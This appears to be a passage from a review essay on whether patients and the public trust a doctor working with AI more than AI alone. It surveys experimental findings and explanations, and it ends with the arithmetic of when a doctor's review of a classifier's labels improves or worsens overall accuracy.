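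Longoni and Bonezzi (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people resisted care from AI, but that the resistance disappeared when AI only supported a human provider's decision. This implies that people also prefer a provider supported by AI to AI alone. Esmaeilzadeh, Mirzaei and Dharanikota (2021), in *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*, cite figures from the same line of research, in which 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis by a health care provider and 26% for one by AI. Those figures do not measure the size of the team's advantage over AI alone, because they compare AI with a provider working without it.

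Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues made both comparisons in one experiment and asked about trust directly. Their 634 US participants had an acute or a chronic illness, and each imagined one of three kinds of care. Some would enter their symptoms into an AI application and receive a diagnosis and treatment options without seeing a doctor. Others would use the application under a doctor who checked its recommendations, discarded some and made the final decision. The rest would visit a doctor who did not use AI. Participants rated five statements about trust from 1 to 5, for a total between 5 and 25.

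Trust averaged 16.0 for the AI alone, 17.1 for the AI with a doctor and 18.4 for the doctor alone. The order was the same for acute illness (16.5, 17.3 and 18.6) and chronic illness (15.4, 16.8 and 18.2). Trust in the AI with a doctor was only about 0.2 standard deviations higher than trust in the AI alone, compared with a difference of roughly 0.7 in the shortlist experiments by Kares and colleagues.

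The team's small lead in trust over the AI alone is uncertain. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared the six combinations of illness and care using Scheffé's test, which is strict because it allows for every comparison a researcher might make. They list no significant difference between the team and the AI alone. If the two illnesses are combined, the published averages give the team a lead of 1.1 points (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 2.0). After a correction for comparing three kinds of care, that lead just misses significance, but the doctor's 1.3-point lead over the team remains significant.

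Participants trusted the team slightly more than the AI alone, but a supervising doctor did not ease their other concerns about AI. Concern about who would be liable for mistakes averaged 21.0 for the AI alone, 21.4 for the team and 18.4 for the doctor, on a scale from 6 to 30. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that patients may not know who is responsible if a doctor wrongly dismisses a good recommendation from the AI. Concern about losing human contact was also similar for the team and the AI alone.

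*Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about documents that explain clinical trials to patients, found a similar ranking. Respondents reported the least trust when AI worked without human involvement and the most when humans worked without AI.

In an online experiment on care plans, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo assured only some participants that humans were still "in the decision loop". According to the university's announcement of the paper (2020), she hypothesised that trust in the AI system would differ between the two groups. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) summarises a study of this kind, in which people trusted the combination of human and AI significantly more when given such an assurance.

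The first description would mean a rise in machine trust, because people rate the AI system more highly, and the second a rise in team trust, because they rate the combination of human and AI more highly. Kares and colleagues found no sign that a human partner made people trust the system more, which favours the second reading. But people who hear that a public service uses AI may not distinguish the system from the service. Some of those who received no assurance that a human would check the plans may also have assumed that one would, which would make the effect of the assurance look smaller.

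Trust in an AI that decides alone can depend partly on the people behind it. In the scenarios of *In AI We Trust* (2019), either an AI or a human using AI made the decision. When the AI decided, participants trusted it more if people had trained it than if automated methods had, but the training method made no difference when a human decided. One participant's trust in the AI rested partly on trusting the data scientists "to know what they're doing".

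### Medical advice labelled "human + AI"

In two experiments by Reis and colleagues, people rated medical advice no higher when it was attributed to a doctor working with AI than when it was attributed to AI alone. The participants, 1,050 in the first experiment and 1,230 in the second, read four short exchanges in which someone asked a digital health platform about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, but one group was told that a doctor had written them, another that an AI had, and a third that the two had worked together. The third group's label was accurate, because ChatGPT drafted every answer, the researchers edited the drafts and a physician checked them.

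In the first experiment, people rated the "human" advice as more reliable than the "AI" advice (d = 0.28) and the "human + AI" advice (d = 0.29). The "AI" and "human + AI" ratings did not differ. With 350 people in each group, the results are hard to reconcile with an advantage of "human + AI" over "AI" of more than about 0.15 standard deviations, so a small sample can't explain why Reis and colleagues found none. Ratings of empathy followed the same pattern.

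The second experiment, with a sample representative of the UK population, gave the same results. People were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had helped produce it, whether or not a doctor was involved (d of at least 0.31 in each case).

At the end, participants could save a fictitious link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. In the "human + AI" group, 22.9% saved it, compared with 18.5% of the "AI" group and 19.3% of the "human" group. The difference between the "human + AI" and "AI" groups is small enough to be due to chance. Participants may also have saved the link out of curiosity, without trusting the platform.

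The doctor's role may be part of the explanation. In the second experiment, the combined label described an AI-supported chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented, so the AI worked first and the doctor corrected it. Few people seem to prefer this order. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 US adults which way of reaching a complex diagnosis they would trust most. Of these, 26.7% chose a doctor who diagnoses first and then uses AI to confirm the result, while only 7.8% chose an AI that diagnoses first and a doctor who then reviews its work.

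The order in which the AI and the doctor act can't explain everything, because the doctor also acted after the AI in the team that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues described, and that team scored slightly higher than the AI alone. Their doctor had explicit authority to discard the AI's recommendations and made the final decision. A doctor who "revises" a chatbot's answer may seem to be editing it rather than making the decision.

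The two experiments also measured different things. Reis and colleagues asked participants about the reliability of a text they had just read, while Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked about trust in a kind of care participants could only imagine. As with the shortlists, participants may have cared less about the source when they could inspect the result. But that can't be the whole explanation either, because the "human" label raised the ratings of the same text.

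### The doctor with AI compared with the doctor alone

Patients who trust a doctor using AI more than AI alone may still prefer a doctor who doesn't use AI. In an experiment by Chen and Cui, 1,762 US adults read about "Doctor M", a doctor with average experience and expertise. One group read nothing about AI, another read that Doctor M did not use it, and the other two read that Doctor M used AI "such as ChatGPT", either moderately or extensively, to evaluate symptoms and decide on treatments. Nobody rated AI alone, so the experiment can't show whether people trusted a doctor using AI more than AI alone.

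Chen and Cui pooled the two groups with AI and compared them with the two without it. Their regression results imply that using AI lowered trust in the doctor as a professional by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust in the doctor as a person fell by about 0.15. The pattern was similar across age groups, education levels and political parties, though the loss of trust was smaller among people who often used AI themselves.

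The size of the effect depends on the baseline. On the same scale, the intention to seek help from Doctor M averaged 0.63 when the doctor used no AI, 0.50 when the description didn't mention AI, 0.34 with moderate use and about 0.30 with extensive use. Stating that the doctor used no AI therefore raised the intention by 0.13 compared with not mentioning AI. Using AI lowered it by about 0.18 compared with not mentioning AI, and by about 0.25 compared with the two groups without AI combined.

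The mention of ChatGPT may have increased the effect. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent facts has a reason to worry about a doctor who consults one, but that reason doesn't apply to a classifier built and tested for lung scans. The participants also rated the doctor rather than the doctor's decisions, and a patient could think less of a doctor for needing help but still trust the resulting diagnosis more.

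Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, found a smaller effect when AI was mentioned less conspicuously. They showed fictitious advertisements for family doctors to 1,276 US adults. The advertisements either left AI out or mentioned that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Trustworthiness ratings averaged 3.88 out of 5 without AI, compared with 3.66, 3.62 and 3.61 for the three uses (d between 0.26 and 0.32). Participants in all three AI groups also rated the doctors as less competent and less empathetic, and were less willing to make an appointment.

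Participants' ratings of a doctor's trustworthiness fell almost as much when the doctor used AI only for administration as when the doctor used it for diagnosis. Fear that the AI would cause a wrong diagnosis can't easily explain this. Some participants may have worried about their data, or suspected that a doctor who advertises AI wants to spend less time with patients. If so, part of the effect comes from what participants infer about the doctor, and more accurate AI would not remove that part.

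In Kirchberger's survey, 62.8% of people said they would most trust a doctor relying on expertise alone. The other options also involved a doctor, and none was AI alone. The survey recorded only first choices, so we can't tell how much less people trusted the other options. Someone who would have rated the doctor alone 9 and a doctor with AI 8 gave the same answer as someone who would have rated them 9 and 2.

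Longoni and Bonezzi, by contrast, found no resistance to AI in a supporting role. Experiments on this question have disagreed for years, perhaps partly because "a doctor who uses AI" can describe very different ways of working.

### What the AI does and when the doctor sees it

In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) varied how AI helped a doctor, who always made the final decision. In their first experiment, 489 people in Germany each imagined four visits to an eye doctor: a screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency with a detached retina, a risk prediction based on retinal images and a glaucoma check-up. For one group, the doctor used no AI. For another, the AI highlighted features in the images (descriptive support). For the third, it also suggested a preliminary diagnosis (diagnostic support).

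After each visit, participants rated three statements from 1 to 7, including "I trust the medical decisions made in this situation." For visits with AI support, this statement measures team trust, because both the doctor and the AI contributed to the decisions. Participants rated the medical provider's trustworthiness separately.

Participants trusted the decisions less when the AI suggested a diagnosis (5.00) than when it only highlighted features (5.37, p = .002, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations) or when there was no AI (5.28, p = .02). Trust did not differ significantly between highlighting and no AI. When asked what would increase their trust, some participants said that the doctor should form an opinion before looking at the AI's.

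The second experiment, with 570 people, tested that suggestion. Some participants read about a concurrent workflow, as in the first experiment, and others about a sequential one, in which the doctor judged the images before seeing the AI's output.

| What the doctor used | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| Highlighted features, concurrent | 5.37 | 5.51 |
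| Highlighted features, sequential | not tested | 5.54 |
| Suggested diagnosis, concurrent | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| Suggested diagnosis, sequential | not tested | 5.35 |

In the concurrent workflow, trust was 0.64 points lower with a suggested diagnosis than with highlighted features (p < .001). In the sequential workflow, the difference was only 0.19 points and not significant. Timing mattered only for suggested diagnoses, since trust with highlighted features was almost the same in both workflows. The effect of the AI's role depended significantly on timing (p = .007), and the pattern held across all four kinds of visit.

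AI support could raise or lower trust in a doctor's decisions. In the second experiment, people trusted the decisions less when the doctor saw an AI-suggested diagnosis alongside the images than when the doctor worked without AI (p = .04). They trusted the decisions more than those of a doctor without AI when the AI highlighted features, in either workflow (p = .04 and .01). This increase is less certain than the drop, because highlighting had no significant advantage in the first experiment.

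Participants' comments help explain the results. Many worried that a suggested diagnosis would sway the doctor, and some wanted the AI to give an independent second opinion. Schaffernak and colleagues also cite research on an imaginary malpractice case in which a doctor had disagreed with correct AI advice about a CT scan. Laypeople penalised the doctor more if he or she had read the scan only once, with the advice, than if he or she had read it first without the advice and then again with it.

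However, a workflow that reassures patients may not be safer. In an experiment by Spillner and colleagues, judging first did not protect participants from the AI's errors, though the participants were not doctors.

The sequential descriptions also changed more than the timing, because the doctor told the patient the initial assessment before consulting the AI. One participant found the AI reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". Researchers could separate the effects of timing and disclosure by describing a doctor who judges first but keeps the assessment private. The distinction matters for lung scans because patients rarely see a radiologist at work and would know about an independent first reading only if someone told them.

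In the first experiment, people were about equally willing to follow the doctor's advice in all three groups (5.42 to 5.62 out of 7), even though their trust differed. Every imagined visit ended with a worrying result and a recommendation to act, so following the advice may have seemed the safe choice. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a mammogram study in which people trusted an AI's readings less than a doctor's but were still willing to have a biopsy the AI recommended. In the second experiment, people were less willing to follow the advice when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis with the images than when the AI highlighted features.

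Most participants were young and worked while studying part-time, and about 70% were women. They never learned whether the AI agreed with the doctor, and knowing this could change how much patients trust a real diagnosis. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded 189 of the 850 respondents because they gave wrong answers about what the AI did or when the doctor used it. Including these people didn't change the main pattern, but their mistakes suggest that many patients would miss such details in a consultation.

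The two experiments show that people trust some human-AI teams more than others. Neither included AI working alone, so they don't show whether people trust any team more than its AI. The table below separates these two comparisons for the main studies of patients and the public.

| Study | Raters | Outcome | Team against machine alone | Team against person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Survey participants | Choice of visit | Higher | Not tested |
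| Longoni and Bonezzi | Consumers | Resistance to care | Higher, by implication | No difference |
| Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues | US adults with an illness | Trust in the kind of care | Slightly higher, uncertain | Lower |
| *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Patients | Trust in preparation of trial documents | Higher | Lower |
| Reis and colleagues (2024) | Members of the public | Reliability of advice | No difference | Lower |
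| Chen and Cui | US adults | Trust in the doctor | Not tested | Lower |
| Reis and colleagues (2025) | US adults | Trustworthiness of the doctor | Not tested | Lower |
| Kirchberger | US adults | Most trusted way to diagnose | Not tested | Lower |
| Schaffernak and colleagues | German adults | Trust in the decisions | Not tested | Lower with a suggested diagnosis seen alongside the images; otherwise similar or higher |

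## Why a team can be rated above its machine

A patient who trusts a doctor working with a classifier more than the classifier alone must think the doctor adds something. She might expect the doctor to take a second look, know her medical history, or answer for a mistake. Researchers have proposed at least six such explanations, and several could be true at once. It helps to know first how much trust the human member adds, because people may trust a team only slightly more than its machine or as much as a person working alone, and these results need different explanations.

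### Three ways to combine trust in the parts

Suppose the patient trusts the doctor more than the classifier. When she rates them as a team, she could average her trust in each. She could also trust the team as much as she trusts the doctor, perhaps because she assumes that the doctor makes the final decision. Or she could trust the team more than either one alone, because she expects each to make up for the other's weaknesses.

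In the first experiment by Kares and colleagues, trust in the source of a balanced list averaged 2.92 for the person, 2.20 for the system and 2.93 for the team. The team would score 2.56 if its rating were the average of the other two, and 2.92 if it matched the rating of its more trusted member. The observed score is much closer to the second prediction, but the data don't rule out the first. The 95% confidence interval for the team's score minus the person's runs from −0.46 to 0.48, which includes the difference of −0.36 that averaging predicts. It also includes a team lead of 0.4 points.

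The other lists help to narrow this down, as do the ratings of care that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues collected on a scale from 5 to 25.

| Ratings | Machine | Person | Average of the two | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kares and colleagues, applicants, balanced | 2.20 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 2.93 |
| Applicants, predominantly male | 1.94 | 2.46 | 2.20 | 2.52 |
| Bonuses, balanced | 2.80 | 3.35 | 3.08 | 3.45 |
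| Bonuses, predominantly male | 2.38 | 2.80 | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, acute illness | 16.5 | 18.6 | 17.6 | 17.3 |
| Chronic illness | 15.4 | 18.2 | 16.8 | 16.8 |

Across the four lists, the team scored about 0.38 points above the midpoint between the person and the system. Judging from the published intervals, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.60. As a group, these participants did not give the person and the system equal weight. The team also scored about 0.11 points above the person, with an interval of −0.14 to 0.35, so participants may have trusted the team as much as the person or somewhat more.

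Patients, by contrast, rated their trust in the doctor with AI at almost exactly the average of their trust in the doctor and their trust in the AI. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, participants trusted advice from a doctor and an AI together no more than advice from the AI alone, which they trusted less than advice from a doctor alone.

In other experiments, people ranked the team above both the human alone and the machine alone. *In Algorithms We Trust?* (Moritz, Witte and Gier-Reinartz, 2024) asked 416 people to judge hiring decisions from an applicant's point of view. They rated an algorithm with a human involved as more trustworthy than a human alone. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) reviews 118 experiments on how people deal with machines. In one, participants chose who should make a moral decision in medicine: a doctor, a computer system, or a doctor advised by the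 system. They chose the advised doctor most often.

So no single formula covers all the results. Participants may also have used different formulas, which a group average would hide. If half of them had rated the team at 2.56 and the other half at 3.30, the average would have been 2.93, even though no one rated the team at the person's level.

### Averaging advice is not averaging trust

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) seems, from its title alone, to support the averaging rule. In the experiment, 89 people saw a display of blue and orange dots and estimated the share of each colour. They then saw a recommendation, gave a second estimate, and learned the true answer. They did this about a hundred times.

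The researchers measured the weight of advice, (*B* − *A*)/(*R* − *A*), where *A* is the first estimate, *R* the recommendation and *B* the second estimate. A participant who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it scores 1, and one who moves halfway scores 0.5. The average weight was 0.57 while the advice was accurate. It fell to 0.32 when the researchers made the advice worse, and recovered only to 0.46 when they restored its accuracy.

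"Averaging" here means that a participant moved toward the advice by a steady fraction of the distance, not necessarily half, whether the advice was close to her own estimate or far from it. The alternatives were that people given distant advice would doubt themselves and move by a larger fraction, or doubt the machine and move by a smaller one. Averaging best described 63 of the 89 participants in the first phase and 50 in the last, but only 36 in both.

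This finding about how people weigh advice has little bearing on how they rate a team, because nobody rated the pair and someone who averages two estimates need not average her trust in their sources. If the true share is 50%, a person who says 47% and a machine that says 53% are both wrong, but their average is exactly right. Something similar happened on a small scale in the phase with poor advice. Participants' final estimates were off by 2.75 percentage points on average, compared with 2.91 for their first estimates and 5.00 for the advice. A person who averages could therefore reasonably trust the result more than either source.

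Love and colleagues also point out that the weight of advice measures only relative trust. A doctor who completely trusts both herself and the classifier and a doctor who trusts neither might both move halfway to the classifier's prediction, but they would presumably rate their teams very differently.

### Expecting the person to catch errors

The most direct reason to trust a team more than its machine is that the person may notice when the machine is wrong. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* compares two imaginary hospitals that use an AI tool to draw up treatment plans. One uses the plans unchecked, while the other has doctors who review the plans and can change them. Someone who expects the doctors to catch bad plans will prefer the second hospital.

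The premise is that the doctors can tell bad plans from good ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, there are nine good plans for every bad one, so the doctors improve on it only if the share of bad plans they correct is more than nine times the share of good plans they spoil. For example, doctors who correct half of the bad plans must spoil fewer than one in 18 of the good ones. The explanation requires only that patients believe doctors manage this, whether or not they do. A patient who pictures a doctor spotting a mistake may not think about the mistakes the doctor could add.

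If this is why people trust the team more, the trust gap should be wide for a machine that often errs and vanish for one that people consider perfect. It should also shrink when people hear that the human team member has no authority to change the machine's output.

A meta-analysis in Moritz's (2025) dissertation, *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions*, provides some support. It combines 73 samples, of 24,578 people in total, reacting to decisions about hiring and other personnel matters. Trust was lower when an algorithm decided than when a human did (a correlation of −.20, or about 0.4 standard deviations). Reactions overall were more negative when the algorithm decided alone than when it supported a human, but almost any explanation of the trust gap would predict that.

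The results for predominantly male lists in the shortlist experiments are evidence against the idea that participants trusted the team more because the employee would catch errors. If that were the reason, the team should have lost its advantage when the employee let through a list with an obvious problem, but it kept most or all of its lead over the system. However, the groups were small, and some participants may not have seen a mistake in the lists.

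### Seeing the individual case

People may also trust a team more because they think a person can see what is unusual about a case. For example, a doctor may know that a patient had pneumonia last winter, while a classifier has only the scan. Chugunova and Sele use the term "uniqueness neglect" for the worry that a machine will not account for what makes someone different. They report that in experiments on medical AI, people who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant to use it.

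This explanation predicts a wide trust gap for decisions about people and a narrow one for decisions that concern objects or follow fixed rules. The move from hiring to bonuses in the shortlist experiments partly tested this, since bonuses seem to follow clearer rules. But with balanced lists, the person's lead over the system fell only from 0.72 points to 0.55, and the team's lead hardly changed. The two tasks may have been too similar, because both lists showed photos and described strengths and weaknesses. Moritz's meta-analysis also found no reliable difference between interviews, screening and career development, although concern about individuality should matter more in an interview than in initial CV screening.

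This explanation is hardest to reconcile with evidence from tasks that involve no individual. Chugunova and Sele describe people who preferred their own forecasts of airline passenger numbers to those of a better algorithm. The worry about individuality may well add to the trust gap in medicine, but it can't explain why people resist machines in tasks like this one.

### Explaining, listening and answering for mistakes

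A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask the doctor to explain it, try to change the doctor's mind, or complain about the doctor. In-Mind lists all three as reasons why people may feel better about AI when a human is involved. Unlike error-catching, these reasons don't require the team to be more accurate. A patient could expect the classifier and the team to be right equally often and still prefer to depend on the team, because the patient would have some recourse if it were wrong. A researcher could look for this by asking people how accurate they expect each to be, as well as how much they trust it. If they expect the same accuracy from both but trust the team more, something other than error-catching explains the difference.

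There is only weak evidence that people trust the team because it can explain itself. With balanced lists in the first shortlist experiment, participants rated how well they could understand the decision at an average of 3.56 for the team, 3.38 for the system and 3.35 for the person. In the second experiment, the averages were 3.52, 3.44 and 3.68. The team's lead over the system was 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.08 in the second, much smaller than its lead in trust.

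If people trust a team more because they can appeal to its human member, her involvement should matter most to those who have just had bad news. Moritz tested this indirectly with 483 people who imagined that a company had either accepted or rejected their job application. Those who imagined being accepted trusted an algorithm with a human involved more than they trusted either an algorithm or a human alone. Human involvement had no such benefit for those who imagined being rejected, but information about how the algorithm decided raised their trust. This is the reverse of the expected pattern. However, the applications were imaginary and participants had no actual means of appeal, so they may not have considered it.

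Moritz's meta-analysis found that people reacted worse to algorithms when they had no way to give input. This suggests that having a say matters, but a human partner doesn't guarantee it. A doctor who must follow the machine's output can listen to a complaint but can't act on it.

Accountability has a similar weakness as an explanation. Although a named person seems able to answer for a mistake in a way a machine can't, a team can blur responsibility, because the doctor can blame the software and its makers can blame the doctor. Chugunova and Sele cite an experiment in which observers found a doctor less at fault for a bad decision if he had followed an automated aid. In the experiment by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, patients were as worried about liability with a supervising doctor as with AI alone. Accountability may therefore explain why people want a human involved without explaining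 why they trust the result.

### Seeing the machine as a tool

People may think of the doctor as the one who decides and of the classifier as one of her instruments, like a stethoscope. If so, when they are asked to rate "the doctor and the classifier", they rate the doctor. Kares and colleagues suggest this as one interpretation of their results. It would explain why the team scored as high as the person, and why the employee scored about the same alone and in the team. It also fits an experiment that Chugunova and Sele describe, in which people approved of professionals who used automated aids but disapproved when the professionals handed over the decision entirely.

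On this view, people who rate the team aren't combining anything, and the machine's accuracy should hardly affect their answer. That is strange even for tools, since a surgeon does worse work with a blunt scalpel.

The main difficulty is that people often trust a person less for using the machine. When Reis and colleagues added "AI" to the label on a doctor's advice, people found the same text less reliable. Chugunova and Sele report experiments in which observers considered doctors less qualified if they consulted an automated aid, but not if they consulted a colleague. If the aid were merely an instrument, using it should not have harmed the doctor's reputation any more than using a stethoscope would.

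Kares and colleagues found no such penalty for the employee, which conflicts with one of these older experiments, from 2007. They offer several reasons for the difference. Participants in the 2007 experiment took the role of patients, while their own participants acted as managers and received a list. People may scrutinise a doctor more closely because more is at stake, and attitudes to software may have changed since 2007. The recent results from Reis and colleagues make the last reason less convincing. It seems more likely that people see software as a tool in some jobs and as a substitute for skill in others. A manager who uses software to sort 103 applications saves time, while a doctor who asks software for a diagnosis may appear not to know the answer.

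### A familiar human presence

A team may be rated above its machine even if the human does nothing useful. In-Mind compares a purely symbolic human role to the picture of a credit card that appears when someone pays with a phone. It has no effect on the payment, but it makes a new process look like an old one. Similarly, patients are used to getting a diagnosis from a doctor, so a doctor's name on the report may be enough to reassure them.

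If familiarity explains the trust gap, the gap should appear even when people know nothing about what the human does, and it should shrink as people get used to AI. The shortlist experiments fit the first prediction, because the gap appeared even though participants learned only that an employee and a system had cooperated. Chen and Cui found that regular users of AI lost less trust in a doctor who used it, which weakly supports the second prediction, though people who already trust AI are probably also more likely to use it.

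Familiarity can't explain why trust changes with the details people are told about a team. Schaffernak and colleagues always described a doctor who made the final decision, but trust still depended on what the AI did and when the doctor looked at it.

Moritz and colleagues tested a related idea. They expected a human's involvement to increase social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person, and thereby increase trust. People who felt more social presence reported more trust. But social presence did not differ significantly between the algorithm, the human and the two together, so it can't account for the differences in trust between them. This result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a person can find a process familiar without feeling that anyone is there.

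People may also prefer a human for reasons unrelated to trust. In an experiment that Chugunova and Sele describe, participants chose whether another person or an algorithm would do a calculation that earned money for a third party. They tended to choose the person, and they punished others who chose the algorithm. Neither trust nor perceived usefulness explained the choice. Some of what looks like trust in a team may likewise be an objection to leaving a decision to a machine.

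### When the same person changes position

An explanation can apply to people who work with a machine without applying to people whose cases it assesses. Researchers in Berlin showed this in three online experiments with 823 people. Each participant worked through ten cases with support from an experienced colleague, an AI or a conventional decision support system. The cases were loan applications in one experiment, simulated X-rays in another and containers of a fictional chemical in the third. The researchers told all participants that the support was more than 90% reliable, but participants later put its reliability at 75% to 85% on average, depending on the task. For half of the participants, the support made one obvious mistake.

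Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the support from 0 to 100. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to have that kind of support alone judge *them*. In the chemical experiment, they imagined living near where the containers would be stored.

| Task | Trust: colleague | Trust: AI | Trust: conventional system | Judged by: colleague | Judged by: AI | Judged by: conventional system |
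|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 2.79 | 3.68 | 3.93 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 3.10 |
| Chemicals | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 2.35 | 3.30 | 3.03 |

When people worked with the human or a machine, they trusted the human more than either machine in every task. When they imagined being judged, the order reversed. They were more willing to accept either machine than the human for loans, the conventional system for X-rays and the AI for chemicals, though the other differences from the human were not significant. One mistake lowered trust in the human about as much as it lowered trust in the machines.

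The reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that people value a human because she sees individual circumstances. If that were the reason, the loan applicant, who has the unusual circumstances, should want a human more than the bank employee does. The researchers suggest that people who are being judged care more about consistency and freedom from bias, while people who want help care more about broad expertise. Accountability is also a poor explanation, because participants thought the human colleague took much more responsibility than the machines did (5.08 out of 7, against 3.66 for the AI in the loan task) but were still less willing to let a human judge them.

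In these experiments, nobody rated a person and a machine together as a team. Participants also did not want a machine to judge them, and every average was below 4, the midpoint of the scale. But the question was about being judged exclusively by one kind of support, so many participants might have preferred a human and a machine together to either alone.

Other research finds that position matters but in the opposite direction. In Moritz's meta-analysis, personnel staff who used algorithms did not react to them significantly worse than to human decisions, whereas people reacted more negatively when the decision affected them. The patients surveyed by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues were also affected, and they trusted a doctor most. Perhaps patients assume that a doctor is on their side, while loan applicants suspect that a bank employee is not. If so, adding a person to a machine should widen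 the trust gap only when raters expect that person's judgement to favour them.

### Users' confidence and control

Being part of the team gives a user a reason to trust it that nobody else has. Research on this goes back to the 1980s and 1990s, when Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people who supervised automated equipment. *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, summarizes Muir's argument that people override a machine when their confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in it. Lee and Moray stressed that the human often has the final say and can reject the machine's suggestion or switch the machine off.

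If a doctor trusts her own judgement more than the classifier's, she can follow its marks when she agrees and dismiss them when she doesn't. From her point of view, their joint readings can hardly be worse than her own. The gap between trust in the team and trust in the machine should be widest among confident users and shrink on cases they find difficult.

Later experiments support the role of self-confidence. Chugunova and Sele describe how Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had people forecast the success of business students and the number of airline passengers. After seeing an algorithm make mistakes, participants often chose their own forecasts, even though the algorithm's were better. Jennifer Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task but varied the alternative to the algorithm. Participants who chose between the algorithm and themselves tended to choose themselves, while those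 who chose between the algorithm and another person tended to choose the algorithm. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so the two sets of results aren't fully comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that people overvalued their own judgement rather than human judgement in general. That could explain why a doctor trusts her team more than her classifier, but not why a patient would also trust the team more.

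The dot-estimation experiment gives similar evidence. When the advice was accurate, it was off by 0.75 points on average, while participants' own first estimates were off by 3.06. Participants saw both errors after every trial, but they still moved only a little more than halfway toward the advice. Their final estimates were off by 1.58 points, about twice the error they would have had by copying the machine. A user who insists on contributing can thus make the team less accurate than its machine, and perhaps trust the team more than the machine.

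Users may value control even when they don't expect to improve anything, which could be why people in the experiments on adjustable forecasts welcomed the chance to change an algorithm's forecasts, even if only slightly. Chugunova and Sele hypothesize, based on the wider literature, that people welcome a machine's advice but resist giving up all authority over the decision. Users who keep some control might report trust in the team when their feeling is closer to relief at still being in charge.

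Yu and colleagues also object that self-confidence is hard to measure and harder to compare with trust. Their own experiment shows how the two can be hard to separate. Thirty people decided whether drinking glasses from a simulated factory were good or faulty, using a warning light that was right between 30% and 90% of the time. They never saw the glass before deciding. After each glass, they learned the answer, rated their trust in the system, and estimated both its accuracy and their own.

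Within five glasses, participants trusted the more accurate systems more than the less accurate ones. Trust rose for systems that were more than 70% accurate, fell for worse ones, and settled close to each system's actual performance. But participants' "own" accuracy was the share of their final decisions that were right, and they made those decisions with the light's help. The two estimates therefore described the machine and the team, although the screen presented them as describing the machine and the user.

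Users in this experiment could outperform the machine without knowing anything about glass, because someone who always did the opposite of a system with 30% accuracy would be right 70% of the time. Participants seem to have learned not to follow bad systems. When they rated their trust at 3 out of 7, they followed the light in 82% of decisions over the first five glasses but in only 52% over the last five. A user who has learned when to ignore a machine has good reason to trust the team more than the machine, even if she could not do the task alone.

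## When the higher trust in the team is justified

Patients may trust a doctor and a classifier together more than the classifier alone. If they only want the correct diagnosis, this higher trust is justified when the doctor corrects more errors than she creates. They may also want an explanation, or someone who will answer for a mistake, and a doctor can provide these without making the diagnosis more accurate.

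### Errors corrected and correct labels overturned

Suppose the classifier labels each scan "tumour" or "clear", and the doctor either confirms the label or overrules it. Let *a* be the classifier's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *o* the share of its correct labels that she wrongly overturns. (In the example of the three doctors, *o* was the share of all scans on which the doctor overruled the classifier.)

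The team gets a scan right if the classifier is right and the doctor keeps its label, which happens on a share *a*(1 − *o*) of scans. It also gets a scan right if the classifier is wrong and she corrects it, which happens on a share (1 − *a*)*c*. The team's accuracy is therefore *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Subtracting the classifier's accuracy, *a*, leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *a*·*o*, so the team is more accurate than the classifier only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *a*·*o*.

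In the table, one doctor reviews 100 scans with each of three classifiers. She always corrects 40% of the classifier's errors and overturns 5% of its correct labels.

| Classifier's accuracy | Errors she corrects | Correct labels she overturns | Team's accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 of 30 | 3.5 of 70 | 78.5% | +8.5 |
| 90% | 4 of 10 | 4.5 of 90 | 89.5% | −0.5 |
| 99% | 0.4 of 1 | 4.95 of 99 | 94.45% | −4.55 |

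The doctor is equally skilled in every row, but a more accurate classifier leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct labels to overturn by mistake. Her changes neither raise nor lower overall accuracy when the classifier's accuracy is *c*/(*c* + *o*), which for her is 0.40/0.45, or about 89%. To improve on a classifier that is right 99% of the time, she would have to correct its errors at more than 99 times the rate at which she overturns its correct labels.

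In practice, *c* and *o* would probably change with the classifier. A doctor who knows that the software is nearly always right may overrule it less, which lowers *o*. But its few remaining errors may be the ones doctors also find hardest to see, which lowers *c*.

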